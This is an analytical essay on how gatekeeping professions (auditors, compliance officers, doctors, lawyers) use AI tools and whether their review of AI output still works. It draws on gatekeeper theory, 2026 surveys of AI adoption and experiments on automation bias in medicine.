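# Who checks the AI when auditors, compliance officers, doctors and lawyers rely on it?

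## What gatekeeping professions do and why their use of AI raises a question

Companies listed on a stock exchange publish accounts every year, and an outside accountant, the auditor, signs an opinion on whether those accounts give a fair picture. If a retailer rents 400 shops, for example, the leases determine how much debt belongs on its balance sheet, so someone on the audit has to read them. In the past, a junior auditor would read a sample of perhaps thirty and enter the terms in a spreadsheet. Now an AI tool can read all 400 and fill a table with rents, end dates and renewal options. The auditor looks over the table, checks it against a few leases, finds nothing odd and signs. Investors and banks that will never see the leases then buy shares and lend money, relying on that signature.

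The tool in this example is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes answers, drafts and summaries. LLMs are good at this sort of reading, but they also hallucinate, meaning that they present false content as fact, such as a renewal option that the lease does not contain or a court case that does not exist. In the table, the invented option looks the same as the real ones. *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026), an opinion article in the trade press, cites recent failures at large firms to control hallucination as a reason to worry about AI in auditing. The question is whether the auditor checked the leases themselves or only checked that the table looked plausible.

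Audit firms are already trying out AI on more than lease tables. In November 2026 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, described a pilot in which AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, reviewed the financial statements of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized British companies. KPMG staff did the same work in parallel. KPMG said the AI examined some issues in more depth than its accountants did, though humans still had to step in, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026). *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the firm's head of audit insisted people remain essential.

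### What a gatekeeper is

The term "gatekeeper" comes from the law of corporate fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish people who neither commit a fraud nor profit much from it, but who could have stopped it. He defined gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An auditor, for example, can withhold a signature that a company needs.

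John Coffee (2006), in *Gatekeepers*, narrowed the idea to professions that vouch for information: auditors, attorneys, securities analysts and credit-rating agencies. Zi (2020), in *Comparative Perspectives on Gatekeeper Regulation under Chinese Securities Law*, points out that a company's key supplier could count as a gatekeeper under Kraakman's definition, because it too can stop a crooked business by refusing to deliver. Coffee's definition excludes suppliers because they don't certify anything. Scholars all count auditors as gatekeepers but have never settled the rest of the list. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, finds that some versions include investment banks and even independent board members.

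These lists grew out of securities law and leave out doctors. A slightly broader definition, which counts any profession whose approval others rely on before they act, includes medicine too. That reliance is what makes an auditor valuable, and it isn't limited to finance. The law often requires this approval. Physicians, accountants and pharmacists need licences, and a human attorney has to file the motion in court, as AEI's *Human by Law* notes in arguing that legal rules will limit what AI can take over.

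What the four professions check, and for whom, differs a good deal.

Auditors test a company's financial statements against evidence such as contracts, bank confirmations and stock counts. The company pays for the audit, but shareholders and lenders rely on it because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Auditors have a duty of professional scepticism, which means they must question evidence even when it looks plausible.

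Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* defines compliance as the internal processes firms use to keep their behaviour in line with the law or wider social expectations. A compliance officer might screen a bank's new customers for money laundering or investigate a complaint about bribery. The officer's client is their employer, but regulators also rely on the work because they cannot watch every firm from the inside. Companies outsource much of this work to law and accounting firms, and the US Department of Justice often gives a company credit for appointing an independent monitor.

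A doctor's check is easier to overlook because it is part of treating the patient. Before prescribing a drug or sending someone to surgery, a doctor checks a claim about what is wrong with the patient, which may come from a scan, a laboratory or a colleague. The patient, the pharmacist who fills the prescription and the insurer who pays for it all rely on the doctor's conclusion.

Lawyers check whether a contract, a prospectus or an argument is legally sound. Their first duty is to the client, so their role as gatekeepers is the most disputed of the four. But other people also act on what lawyers sign. Investors rely on a lawyer's opinion that nothing suggests a prospectus contains misstatements, and judges assume that the cases cited in a brief exist.

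### What a working check needs

A gatekeeper's check protects people only if the gatekeeper has the skill to see an error, is attentive enough to look for it, is independent of what they are examining, and faces consequences for failing.

The most obvious requirement for checking work is skill. Someone who has never worked through a lease will not notice that a summary of one omits a renewal option. Checking also requires attention, because an expert who skims finds about as much as a novice. Professional scepticism is largely a rule about attention, requiring auditors to keep looking when everything seems fine.

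Independence usually means independence from the client, which AI can weaken in new ways. In November 2026 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on auditors who share AI-derived insights with the companies they audit. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that such sharing can threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity and independence, although the guidance does not ban the use of AI. The concern is reasonable, because an auditor who regularly gives management useful findings about its business is drifting into the role of adviser and may end up auditing decisions based on that advice. Independence can also mean independence from the method that produced the work, and a reviewer who asks an LLM whether an LLM's summary is correct may have little of it.

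Gatekeeper theory focuses mainly on the consequences of lying. A company selling shares for the first time has a lot to gain from a lie, and investors cannot easily catch it. An audit firm, by contrast, vouches for many clients over many years and builds up what Coffee calls reputational capital, so a single exposed lie should cost it more than any one client pays. It could also be sued or lose its licence. Professionals seem to accept that they will be blamed for errors. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 47% said that the individual professional is ultimately responsible for an error in AI-assisted work.

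### Gatekeepers failed before AI

Enron's collapse in 2001 counted against this theory. The Texas energy company went bankrupt that December after publishing accounts that hid much of its debt. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five big accounting firms, had signed those accounts and collapsed within a year. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* treats the case as a model of gatekeeper failure. *Gatekeeper Failures*, Fox's (2008) review of Coffee's book, describes a wider wave of scandals in which hundreds of companies had to restate their financial statements.

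Fox's definition of gatekeeper failure is useful for thinking about AI. A gatekeeper fails when it verifies a statement that it knows is false, or that it could have found to be false with reasonable effort. It can therefore fail without lying, by signing something it hasn't checked.

Coffee argues that so many gatekeepers failed at once because, during the 1990s, they had less to fear and more to gain from going along with management. Zi sets out the three explanations in the book. The first is weaker deterrence. In 1994 the US Supreme Court ruled that private plaintiffs could not sue auditors and lawyers merely for aiding a securities fraud, and Congress then made securities suits harder to bring. The second is pressure from managers. By Zi's figure, work other than auditing made up more than 70% of the big accounting firms' revenue in 2002, so an unwelcome audit opinion put a much larger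 business at risk. The third is the stock market bubble, during which investors were making too much money to care about who had vouched for a company. Fox, borrowing Coffee's phrase, also says the watchdogs became "the pets of those who feed them", because managers hire and fire most gatekeepers.

Langenbucher lists three ways reputation can fall short as a safeguard: gatekeepers' failures are often not visible to the market, fees from one client can outweigh a firm's wider stake in its reputation, and some firms may rationally prefer to be known as accommodating. Zi adds that reputation disciplines only firms that compete on it, and that a few very large firms selling much the same service may not need to.

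In compliance, the restraints look even weaker. Eckstein and Shapira found that outside advisers almost always come through a scandal unharmed. This is partly because shareholders who want to sue can't get the internal documents they need, and the executives who have those documents don't want them used in court. Executives can say they relied on the experts, who can say they relied on what the executives told them. If they use an AI tool, both can say they relied on that too.

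Michael Power made a broader complaint in *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book about the rapid growth of checking in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and quality audits joined financial ones. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects his worry that a check can become a ceremony that reassures people without telling them much. Professionals were already carrying out nominal reviews, which exist on paper but are too quick or too shallow to find errors, before LLMs existed. Power returned to his thesis 25 years later in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022) and asked whether digitisation requires changes to it.

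AI-assisted audits should therefore be compared with the audits that firms actually performed, including Andersen's. Coffee explains the older failures by problems with gatekeepers' independence and the consequences they faced. Enron's auditors presumably had the accounting skills they needed, but the new concern is mainly that AI may erode skill and attention, even among honest professionals.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

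One question is who checks the professional work done with AI, such as a lease table, a diagnosis or a brief. The other is who checks the AI tool itself. For a tool that reads leases, this would include checking whether anyone tested it on similar leases, how often it misses a clause, and whether a recent update changed that rate.

Answering one question well doesn't answer the other. Suppose an independent tester has confirmed that a tool reads 98 leases in 100 correctly. An auditor with 400 leases can still expect about eight wrong rows in the table, and the test result doesn't show which ones. If the auditor finds and fixes all eight, that helps this client, but it doesn't inform another firm that uses the same tool.

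A small industry is forming to address the second question. Langenbucher uses the term "AI-gatekeepers" for bodies that monitor, validate or certify whether AI providers and users comply with the law. (The AI does not do the gatekeeping.) These bodies include established audit firms, small specialist newcomers, and public or publicly accredited bodies. Because someone has to pay them, they face their own version of the Andersen problem.

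### The argument that oversight is lost

The pessimistic case about AI in these professions has six premises.

1. The professions rely on AI for checking work, and not only for drafting letters. Regular use of some kind is certainly common: 74% of the professionals surveyed by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to them, use AI several times a week.
2. People check a reliable tool less. Psychologists call this automation complacency: monitoring a tool less closely because it usually works.
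3. Reliance erodes the skill to check. Experienced people lose practice, and trainees never acquire the skill because the AI did the work they would have learned from.
4. Shared tools make errors coincide. If two firms, or an auditor and a client, use the same model, the second reader tends to miss what the first one missed.
5. Liability does not restore care. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence fails to get people reading again.
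6. No outer check catches the rest. An outer check is anyone beyond the professional who can catch the error: an opponent, a court, a regulator, an insurer or an independent tester.

A professional's signature is valuable because it shows that someone has checked the work. If the professional signs off on an AI's output without checking it, that oversight is lost, but investors, patients and judges still act on the signature.

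The premises correspond to the conditions for a working check. Complacency removes attention, lack of practice removes skill, shared tools undermine independence, and weak liability means professionals face little penalty for failing. The claim about outer checks matters because if courts and regulators reliably caught whatever professionals let through, the public might be fairly safe, even though the professions would have lost their purpose. A premise may hold for auditors but fail for trial lawyers, and it can be worrying even if it holds only in some professions.

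Suppose, for illustration, that an AI tool misreads 20 contracts in 1,000. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60%, meaning that they find and correct 60% of the tool's errors, leaves 8 errors. An outer check that finds a quarter of those leaves 6. If the reviewer stops really reading, the catch rate falls towards zero, nearly all 20 errors reach the outer check, and about 15 get past it. If the outer checker uses the same model as the tool, it will probably catch less than a quarter, because that model is prone to miss the errors that reach it.

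Supporters of the rival view take the same numbers and add how many of the 1,000 contracts the professional would have misread without AI. If that number is 40, the old system, with the same outer check, let 30 errors through, while the new one lets through 15 with no human review. On this view, AI may check better than the professional did, which would make the human check either a useful extra or a waste of money. A tool can read every lease instead of thirty, does not get tired in the busy season, and has no consulting contract to protect. Supporters have in mind evidence such as KPMG's remark that the AI in its pilot asked better questions than its accountants. *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality* (Rapps, 2026) offers a milder version, suggesting that auditors' distrust of AI could raise the standard of transparency for the whole audit, including human work.

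## How widely these professions use AI and how often they test it

The pessimistic argument assumes that gatekeepers rely on AI to check work, not only to draft letters. Surveys from 2026 leave little doubt that most people in audit, compliance and law use AI in some form. The surveys are less clear about what the AI does, and they contain very little on whether anyone tests its output.

Thomson Reuters ran the broadest survey, questioning 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026. It found that 74% use AI at least several times a week, including 44% who use it several times a day. These figures combine lawyers with people in tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade, so neither describes lawyers in particular. Neither this survey nor the others discussed below included doctors, so none of this evidence shows that doctors rely on AI.

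In Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) of 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit, 83% answered yes to "Is your organization currently using AI tools?" They could answer yes even if only other departments, such as marketing, used AI. When the survey asked specifically about ethics and compliance tasks, about 30% of teams did not use AI for them, and about half had started within the past year. konaAI, which sponsored the survey, sells AI software to compliance departments.

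Most surveys of auditors cover internal auditors, who examine a company's controls for its board and do not sign the opinion that investors rely on. In a May 2026 poll of 161 chief audit executives, 93% reported at least some use of AI (Gartner, 2026). *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) gives a similar figure.

The evidence on the accounting firms that do sign opinions is thinner. The research company IDC surveyed more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals for Caseware, which sells audit software. IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports that 66% said AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in some functions, or in a pilot. A firm with one pilot therefore counts the same as one that uses AI on every audit.

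### Checking work and clerical work

In late 2025 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) and the software company AuditBoard asked senior internal audit leaders in North America how much they used AI to plan audits, assess risks, do fieldwork and write reports. For planning, 35% reported extensive use and 33% occasional use, and the figures for reporting were almost the same. For fieldwork, when auditors test transactions and read contracts, only 19% reported extensive use and 39% occasional use.

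A second Gartner (2026) poll, of 743 audit professionals, had similar results. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, mostly helped them with isolated tasks such as preparing for an audit, writing up the issues they had found and reviewing drafts. Only 30% used it for audit testing and 12% for quality assurance reviews. In the IIA survey, about two-thirds of respondents used AI for planning and for reporting, and 58% used it at least occasionally in fieldwork. Gartner asked only about generative AI, and fieldwork covers more than testing, which may partly explain why the IIA's fieldwork figure is higher than Gartner's testing figure.

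In the Compliance Week survey, nearly 40% of organisations used AI for risk assessment and monitoring, about a third for regulatory reporting and 63% for communications. For each of the six tasks with both figures, the share using AI now and the share planning to use it add up to about 100%: 40 and 61 for risk assessment, 20 and 80 for tariffs, and 63 and 37 for communications. Separate questions about present and future use would hardly produce that pattern six times. Respondents probably marked each task as either "now" or "planned", and the percentages leave out everyone who marked neither. If so, fewer than 40% of all organisations use AI for risk assessment, and the survey report is wrong to conclude that companies are cutting back on AI for training and communications.

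Some audit work outside fieldwork also requires judgment. An auditor who drafts an issue has to say how serious it is, and a manager reading a fluent AI draft may accept its account of the problem along with its wording. Planning matters even more. If an AI tool helps choose which subsidiaries to visit and leaves out one that has invented customers, nobody will test that subsidiary's sales, however careful the fieldwork is elsewhere. This would be an omission error, a problem people miss because the tool did not flag it, and it would leave no trace in the audit file. Internal auditors already use AI heavily in planning, so the low figures for AI use in testing understate how much they depend on it.

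### Policies and tests

In *AI in the Audit Room*, Klokner (2026) reports that most organisations now use AI and have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. When errors surface, internal audit often finds them, and by then the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

Many internal audit teams have not organised their use of AI either. In Gartner's May poll, 38% of chief audit executives had an AI strategy and 39% were developing one. Only 15% had defined, organised uses for AI, while about half described individuals using tools as they saw fit. It's hard to measure a tool's error rate when each auditor uses a different tool for a different purpose.

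Employers don't know about some of this use. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 34% of professionals admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to underreport breaking rules. In the Compliance Week survey, 42% named unknown or unmanaged use by employees as a problem. A careful lawyer might use an unsanctioned tool well, but the firm can't test a tool it doesn't know about. A partner reviewing a memo may not realise that an AI wrote the first draft, and so have no reason to check whether the cited cases exist.

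Testing a tool's output is simple in principle. For the 400 leases in the earlier example, a firm could draw 50 at random, have someone read them without seeing the AI's table, and compare the results. KPMG did something similar on a larger scale in its pilot, where staff worked in parallel with the AI. None of these surveys reports how often professionals do this in ordinary work, and the UK's audit regulator found that audit firms did not measure AI's effect on quality.

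Two figures on AI auditing and testing don't show that professionals check the AI output they rely on. Loupe reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. An audit plan lists the parts of a company that internal audit will examine, so this most likely means that the auditors examine the company's AI, such as a model that approves loans. They can do that without ever testing the tool that summarises their own evidence. Loupe works for Sikich, a firm that sells internal audit services and so has an interest in the demand for such assessments. An interviewee in AI Magazine (2026) cited a company survey in which 79% of organisations audit or test AI models. Testing a model before adopting it is useful, but it doesn't show which rows are wrong in a table the model later produces.

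Optro's *Focus on the future 2026*, a software vendor's survey of internal audit leaders, found that only 28% were confident in their team's ability to audit AI risks effectively. KPMG's *2026 Nordic Internal Audit Survey* found that internal auditors' use of AI had grown beyond their capacity to give assurance about it. Yet the interviewee in AI Magazine said that more than 90% of chief financial officers trust internal auditors to verify AI outputs. The samples differ, but if both figures are roughly right, most finance chiefs are relying on a check that most internal audit leaders aren't confident their teams can perform.

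The closest thing to a measured result is a May 2026 survey of more than 2,000 finance, legal, risk and sustainability professionals by Workiva, which sells reporting software. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached investors, other outsiders or the board. Companies that never audit their AI couldn't have found such errors this way, so the true share may well be higher. There is no matching figure for errors people made without AI, so the result can't show that AI made company reports worse.

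The table sets use, written policy and testing side by side.

| Who answered | Use of AI | Written policy or strategy | Testing of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields (Thomson Reuters, 1,816 people) | 74% several times a week | 35% of those with a named strategy say daily practice does not match it | No figure |
| Compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders (Compliance Week and konaAI, 193 people) | 83% of organisations; about 70% for compliance tasks | 25.5% strong governance, 33% moderate, 24.5% limited | No figure |
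| Chief audit executives (Gartner, 161 people) | 93% | 38% have a strategy | No figure; 54% had not started to measure financial return |
| Internal audit professionals (Gartner, 743 people) | 30% for audit testing | No figure for this sample | No figure; 12% use AI in quality assurance reviews |
| Internal audit functions (Loupe) | 90% | No figure | 77% include AI assessments in audit plans, probably of the company's AI |
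| Audit and accounting professionals (IT Brief New Zealand, over 1,000 people) | 66%, including pilots | No figure | 64% say validation should always be required |
| Finance, legal, risk and sustainability staff (FM magazine, over 2,000 people) | No figure | No figure | 26% of executives say internal audits found AI errors that had got out |
| Doctors | No figure | No figure | No figure |

In the Caseware survey, 64% of respondents think validation should always be required when AI informs a judgement behind an audit conclusion. That is a professional norm, and people often fall short of their norms in the busy season. About a third of respondents did not endorse "always", even though giving the strict answer in a survey committed them to nothing.

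### What the surveys cannot show

The sponsors have an interest in these results, because Thomson Reuters, konaAI, Caseware and Workiva all sell software to the kinds of people they surveyed. They have reason to exaggerate adoption, since a professional who thinks everyone else has AI is more likely to buy some. Alarming findings can also help them sell. Thomson Reuters reports that 41% of professionals who use AI at work lack access to tools that meet the standards of their profession. It calls such tools "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which is also the name of its own product standard. The finding may still be true, but the company chose the definition of an adequate tool, and its own products meet that definition.

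People also chose whether to take part in these surveys. Both Gartner polls took place at webinars, and if the subject was AI, auditors who avoid it had little reason to attend. If people whose organisations use AI were twice as likely to answer a survey about it as people whose organisations don't, a result of 83% would imply a true figure of about 71%. That is a sizeable error, but most organisations would still be using AI, so self-selection probably doesn't change the broad finding on adoption.

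Small samples add to the uncertainty. Even if Compliance Week had chosen its 193 respondents at random, the 25.5% reporting strong governance would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

A worse problem is that respondents and researchers don't seem to agree on what AI terms mean. In the Compliance Week survey, 90% of organisations using AI had deployed generative tools "such as ChatGPT and Claude", but only 51% said they used large language models, which ChatGPT and Claude are built on. Many respondents evidently either did not know this or read the options as separate products.

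The governance figures have a similar weakness. Compliance Week asked about use and governance in a single question, and respondents could answer that they used AI with strong, moderate or limited governance, or that they did not use it. Those whose organisation used AI with no governance had no accurate option. Optro found that 63% of organisations had not defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework, while the survey cited in AI Magazine found AI governance rules at 70% of organisations. These results may not conflict, because a one-page memo on ChatGPT could count as a rule without being a framework. But none of them alone is a reliable measure of the share of organisations that govern AI.

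Gartner's press releases can make it unclear which group its 93% adoption figure covers. The August release opened with the figure and then described a poll of 743 audit professionals, so a reader would naturally connect the two, but the September release attributed the same figure to the 161 chief audit executives. Compliance Week published its report in April 2026, but the data on AI use are older than that date suggests, because a Compliance Week article dated January already gives the main results.

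Even a survey with a perfect sample and clear questions can't measure how often reviewers catch AI errors. People who say they check AI output may mean that they rework the calculation or that they glance at the page, and they may not remember which they did. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing where the errors are and watching what the reviewer does.

### Whether professionals are enthusiastic

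James Bourke, an analyst at Gartner, describes audit professionals as enthusiastic about AI and "eager to transform their work". Some survey results support this. In the Compliance Week survey, 84% said AI had made their department more efficient, and in the IIA survey, 83% expected their internal audit function to use more AI over the next year. The most worrying result is from the Workiva survey, in which 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that appears in annual reports without human review. Among practitioners, who presumably see more of the errors, the figure was still 76%. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* describes a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper in which about 81% of respondents were confident in their AI results, but only 36.2% reported having an AI policy.

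Confidence is lower among compliance and audit professionals. Only 42% of respondents in the Compliance Week survey trusted AI output, and 48% were neutral. In the Caseware survey, 53% agreed that AI can improve audit quality. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 48% of professionals feared that AI would harm the development of independent judgement, and 45% worried about its effect on learning through experience. Lawyers expected juniors to need 1.7 years longer before others could trust their judgement, while tax professionals expected them to need a year less.

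Many professionals also use AI because other people want them to. In the Compliance Week survey, 48% of respondents said executives were the main force behind adoption, and another 15% said boards were. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 78% of corporate clients called AI-enabled quality improvements from their advisers very important or essential. In the Workiva survey, 89% of investors worried about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures, yet 40% tracked the percentage of tasks done without human intervention as a measure of AI's return. That measure gives finance chiefs a reason to remove human reviewers, even though doing so would worry investors.

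Many executives can therefore fairly be called enthusiastic about AI, but the professions as a whole are more accurately described as using it often while doubting it. That combination is better for the public than enthusiasm, provided the doubt leads people to check the AI's work.

### How far the first premise holds

The premise that professionals rely on AI is about as well supported as surveys can make it for clerical work. For checking work, the surveys put use among internal auditors at between 30% and 58%, much of it occasional, or at about two-thirds if planning counts as part of the check, as it should. About 70% of compliance teams use AI for compliance tasks, though most are too new to it to have settled habits. The Caseware survey shows interest among external auditors, but its figure includes pilots, so it can't establish that the people signing opinions already depend on AI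 for their evidence. The surveys also show frequent use in a group that combines lawyers with other professions, but they provide no evidence about doctors.

The evidence that auditors' use of AI is growing is clearer than the evidence of how many use it. In a third announcement, in January, Gartner (2026) reported that 83% of audit functions were using or piloting AI, ten points below the share of audit executives who reported some use in May. Part of that rise may be due to a change in wording between the two. But Gartner also reported in January that another 12% planned to adopt AI within the year, and most of the internal audit leaders in the IIA survey expected their teams to use more of it.

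## Why people check a reliable tool less

The doubts professionals express about AI protect investors and patients only if those doubts lead someone to open the lease or look at the scan again. The second premise is that people gradually stop checking when a tool usually works.

Psychologists distinguish automation complacency, which is checking a tool's output too little, from automation bias, which is giving that output more weight than the other evidence warrants. An auditor who skims the lease table because it was right all year is complacent. Bias can affect even an auditor who checks carefully. For example, they might open a lease, find no renewal option, and conclude that they must have missed the clause because the table lists one. Giving auditors more time might help with complacency but do little about bias.

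*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) follows the field's usual practice of dividing the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which people follow a tool's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss what it did not flag. Omission errors are harder to guard against. An auditor can check the lease for an option listed in the table, but to find one the table left out, they have to read the whole lease, which is the work the firm bought the tool to avoid.

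### How attention drifts away from a tool that works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than a person does, then ask the person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Earlier vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also worried that operators who rarely take over forget how to, but attention can lapse even in operators who still have the skill.

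Checking a reliable tool is hard because its errors are rare. Suppose checking one row of the lease table takes ten minutes. If one row in ten is wrong, the auditor finds an error for every 100 minutes of checking, on average. If one row in a hundred is wrong, finding one takes nearly 17 hours. Each correct row also makes the checking seem unnecessary. With eight wrong rows among 400, an auditor who reads 50 at random has about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. Many auditors would stop there and feel they had been thorough.

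Other work then competes for their attention. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed laboratory studies in which people did several tasks at once, such as steering a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the system's failures, while people with other tasks missed many of them. Those with other tasks missed more when the system's reliability had been steady than when it had kept changing. Experts were complacent too, and practice alone did not prevent it. An auditor is in much the same position in the busy season, with a dozen open questions and one table that has never caused trouble.

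Checking also takes effort. Rosbach and colleagues note that automation bias appears even in people who have only one task, and that the difficulty of verifying the output may be one reason. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or so, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to think through the case. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) suggests that the difficulty of checking might explain why AI has helped doctors more with marking suspicious spots on images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

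People with limited time check less where they rarely find errors and more where they often do. This doesn't require laziness or bad faith, and for most purposes it is good management. It becomes a problem when other people rely on the check. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that keeping a human in the loop assumes the human will review consistently and well, which does not always happen.

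### Experiments with wrong advice

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers have to know where the errors are, so they often plant them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

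Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%.

These alarming numbers compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of tools in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

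The same caution applies to a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

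Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases in the flawed set had erroneous recommendations, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The trial shows that doctors do worse with flawed AI advice than with good AI advice, and that 20 hours of training did not fully prevent this. It had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. Both groups had AI, so it also can't show that doctors who used AI did worse than doctors who worked without it, as some summaries say. Members of the same team have since tested warning signals as a remedy, in Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral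 Nudges*.

A small British study includes the comparison that these two lack, and it used a real commercial tool. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with AI prompts marking suspicious areas. In 14 of the cases, the AI had missed a cancer. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

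This is the clearest evidence of omission errors among professionals. The readers had already shown that they could find most of these cancers, and having seen the images before should, if anything, have helped them the second time. Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer fixations per second on those cases (0.44 against 0.47), which is consistent with readers searching less where the AI had marked nothing, though the change is small. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, however, the readers were right more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own. They also warned vendors not to do this by adding prompts, because readers took a median of 34 seconds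 over cases with four or more prompts, against 25 seconds for cases with none.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone made a commission error, switching to a wrong answer after the AI gave wrong advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

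The 7% rate from Rosbach and colleagues is lower than the figures from Dratsch and colleagues, but the two measure different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert was right at first and then abandoned the right answer because of the AI's advice. Their rate therefore excludes experts who were wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

### The Spanish simulation and the invented drug

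An unaided group also matters because doctors and AI sometimes make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctors its suggestions. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

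The assistant helped overall. After adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while doctors who could not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Only the difference of about 17 points could be due to seeing the advice, and it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). The plausible range ran from slightly less agreement with wrong suggestions to 37 points more. The overreliance result is therefore inconclusive, and a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

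The researchers also found that AI lowered accuracy by nearly eight points in the easiest quarter of cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they defined the easiest cases as those the unaided doctors got right most often, so the doctors with AI had much more room to do worse than to do better.

In most of these experiments, reviewers could not find out during the task that the tool was wrong, but in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) they could. The researchers told 105 physicians to imagine treating an invented disease with an unproven drug, and showed them 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled either highly or barely sensitive to it. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients given the drug recovered, as did 20% of those not given it. The physicians saw each result immediately.

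The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100, giving averages of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer was 50 for both.

Their rating for the "barely sensitive" patients was therefore almost exactly right, possibly because they had left about 13 of those 30 patients untreated and could see what happened without the drug. They had left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so by following the labels they had missed the evidence that would have shown the labels were wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians left about 19 of the "barely sensitive" patients untreated and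 still rated the drug's effectiveness for them at 47.

Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. The researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier study of ordinary internet users, so it may reflect how people use labels more than anything about medicine or AI. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on whom they treated. If that holds more widely, the doubts that auditors and compliance officers express in surveys are weak evidence of whether they check.

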